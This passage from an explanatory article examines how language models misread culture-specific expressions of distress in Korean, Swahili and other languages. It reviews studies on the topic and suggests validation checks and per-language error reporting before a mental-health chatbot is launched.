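| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.7% | 4.64 |

EXAONE, from the South Korean company LG, wrote much more appropriate replies than the other small models, although Llama and Mistral were slightly better at labelling the emotion. So a model can reply more appropriately to Korean speakers than other models do without recognising their feelings more accurately. This is a problem for developers who judge a support tool by how much people like its replies.

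Lee and colleagues say EXAONE gained cultural knowledge from its Korean training data. They argue that fluency can't explain its lead, because the other small models are about the same size. But more Korean text should also make a model more fluent, and the rating for cultural appropriateness included grammar. They acknowledge that their comparison of English and Korean can't fully separate language from culture.

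The results for "jeong" and "han" are a clearer sign of missing emotion categories. Models almost never chose them correctly when given only the words. With Korean dictionary definitions, accuracy rose to at most 17.7% for "jeong" and 13.5% for "han". Adding these emotions lowered overall accuracy by about 3 points both in Korean and in English translation, so weak Korean isn't the whole explanation. However, the two lead authors wrote and labelled the dialogues, and other Korean speakers might have labelled some of them differently.

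*I Understand How You Feel* (2026) found a similar weakness in small models that wrote validating replies in more than one language. The models scored well on respect and safety, but worse on acknowledging feelings and reflecting them accurately. A polite, cautious reply can therefore pass a safety review even if it responds to the wrong feeling.

### Four causes that look alike

An unhelpful reply to "nafikiria sana" could have at least four causes:

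- The model has poor Swahili and misunderstands the message as a whole.
- It understands the message but lacks local crisis knowledge, and suggests an American helpline.
- It understands the feeling but offers comfort in a way that seems cold or excessive to a Kenyan.
- It has good Swahili and local knowledge, but thinks the phrase means ordinary worry.

Only the last involves a shifted emotion category. More Swahili text might help with the first and last, and an up-to-date list of services would fix the second.

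Language models may well have poor fluency in Kenya's indigenous languages. *State of NLP in Kenya* (Amol, Chimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a major collection of Kenyan texts with about 1.8 million words of Swahili and 1.3 million of Dholuo, a language with 5 million speakers. Models learn from other sources too, but the survey finds that most of the country's indigenous languages have little digital text.

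*Building Multilingual Datasets for Predicting Mental Health Severity through LLMs* (2024) translated English posts into several languages. GPT-3.5 rated suicide risk less accurately in every other language than in English, with the largest drop, 7 points, in Turkish. The newer GPT-4o-mini did about equally well in most of the languages. Every version of the posts described the same people, so the drops must have come from the translations or the models' language ability, not from different ways of expressing distress. Because the posts were translated, the test can't show how a model handles idioms that Turkish speakers would have used themselves.

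Separate ratings can help identify the other causes. *SPLIT* (Chorna, 2026) compares three models in English and Ukrainian, using 500 prompts about stress, panic, loneliness, displacement and tension. It scores replies separately for empathy, natural language and cultural grounding. A reply that scores well on the first two but poorly on the third probably lacks local knowledge. A low empathy score is harder to interpret, because the model may have misunderstood the feeling, or understood it and responded badly.

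In *Too Polite to be Human*, Park, Kim and Kim studied norms by varying speakers' relative status, their closeness and whether the situation was pleasant, and comparing models' judgments with those of Korean speakers. Most models showed too much empathy. Awkward wording is unlikely to explain this result, because the task tested how the models interpreted conversations, not how well they wrote Korean.

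Two studies compared English and Chinese versions of the same material. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) had models rate the severity of depression in each post, 30 times per language, and took the most common answer, which reduces random variation. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* found that in English, models judged depression as more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist. A Chinese speaker might get fewer referrals for the same symptoms. But earlier research found the same pattern in people, so models may have learned a real difference in attitudes. The Chinese word for depression may also suggest a different level of severity. Comparing two languages can't distinguish between these explanations.

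Changing only the nationality and language in a prompt isn't enough to adapt a simulated patient. *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (2026) tried this with a patient that experts had checked in English, and AI judges misjudged the severity more often in the other languages. Either the dialogues had lost symptoms or the judges had missed them. Clinicians who speak each language could determine which by rating the same dialogues.

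Some differences have little to do with emotion words. *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (2026) explains that systems that detect depression from pitch can fail in languages such as Mandarin, where pitch also distinguishes words. *MATCHA* (2026) found that Chinese and English social-media posts differed more by platform and language than by disorder, but could not separate the effects of culture from differences in who uses each platform.

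To test for a shifted category, clinicians who speak Swahili could write three versions of a message that differ only in one part: "nina wasiwasi" (I am worried), the idiom "nafikiria sana", or a description of thoughts that keep returning and won't stop. The clinicians and the model would then rate the severity of each version. If the model's rating matched the clinicians' for the description but it rated the idiom like worry, it would have misinterpreted the idiom. If its ratings were wrong for all three, poor Swahili would be a more likely cause. None of the studies above ran this test, and none tested a support chatbot with Swahili or Luganda speakers.

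### The case for using imperfect tools

Many people already use English terms for their distress. The Nairobi patients used both "stress" and "depression", so a tool without these words would lack part of their own vocabulary. But the words had taken on local meanings. Patients described stress as everyday hardship, such as lack of food, and depression as what follows if stress continues, with effects such as "a sound in the heart".

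Backe and colleagues describe research in Liberia in which the most prominent idiom was the English word "frustration". People used it for troubles of the mind and heart, with changes in behaviour that went beyond everyday sadness. A chatbot that knew only the usual English meaning, which is close to anger, could misunderstand a Liberian writing in English.

Standard questionnaires can also work in other languages. *Why local concepts matter* identified three Swahili concepts of distress: "huzuni" (deep sadness), "msongo wa mawazo" (stress or too many thoughts) and "hofu" (fear). Their measurement properties were comparable to those of standard scales for depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder, which supports using the standard scales where the study took place. But West and colleagues cite research in which the PHQ-9, a nine-question version of the PHQ-8, performed poorly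 among Luganda speakers.

The strongest argument for an imperfect tool is that many people have no clinician to talk to. In a district where nobody screens for depression, a tool that identifies 60 of every 100 people who have it could help those 60 get care, provided the district can handle the referrals, including false alarms. If the tool replaces a nurse who identifies 80, it leaves 20 more without help. It could therefore be useful as an additional route to care, but harmful if people have to screen positive before they can see a clinician.

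The people interviewed in Rakai said that talking to counsellors, relatives or trusted friends relieves both kinds of distress. A chatbot might help someone prepare for such a conversation even if it can't diagnose their distress. The exact label matters less for this use, but the chatbot still has to recognise an emergency.

### What to check before launch

A screening tool should use a questionnaire that researchers have validated with speakers of the language. Translation alone isn't enough, because the original may leave out signs that local people consider important. *Complementing standard western measures of depression with locally co-developed instruments* describes how researchers interviewed Luo people in western Kenya about moods, idioms, stressors and support, then used the answers to develop a Luo depression measure. *Developing and validating a perinatal depression screening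 tool in Kenya* (Green, 2018) describes a tool that combines Western criteria with local idioms. Kaiser's review cites evidence from Sri Lanka that idioms of distress predicted difficulties in daily life better than standard scales alone.

Clinicians who speak the language should review real conversations as well as test prompts. They can tell whether a reply is awkward, culturally unsuitable or based on a misunderstanding. They should also check the terms the tool introduces. In Nepal, health workers' terms for psychological trauma carried a stigma because people associated them with karma.

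The chatbot should keep the user's own words. Its notes for a clinician could include "nafikiria sana", with "possible low mood" as a separate interpretation, so that a Swahili-speaking clinician can correct it. It should also ask what the thoughts are about, when they started, and whether they interfere with sleep, work or medication. If there is any sign of danger, it should ask directly about suicide and safety at home. These questions shouldn't depend on whether the chatbot has labelled the phrase as depression.

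Developers should report errors separately for each language, since an overall figure can hide a large gap. Suppose a tool is tested on 900 English speakers and 100 Swahili speakers, all with depression, and identifies 90% of the first group but 60% of the second:

(810 + 60) / 1,000 = 87%

The overall figure looks good, but the tool misses four in ten Swahili speakers with depression. Developers should also report how often it wrongly flags people without depression, because a tool could catch every case by flagging everyone.

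These figures require more people than many studies include. If a tool identifies about 80% of cases, the number of people with depression needed to measure that within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, is roughly:

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

That is 246 people in each language whose depression a clinician has confirmed by interview. If one in ten users has depression, developers would have to interview about 2,500 users to find that many. Recruiting through clinics would be faster, but it would leave out people who have never sought care, whom a chatbot is most likely to reach first.
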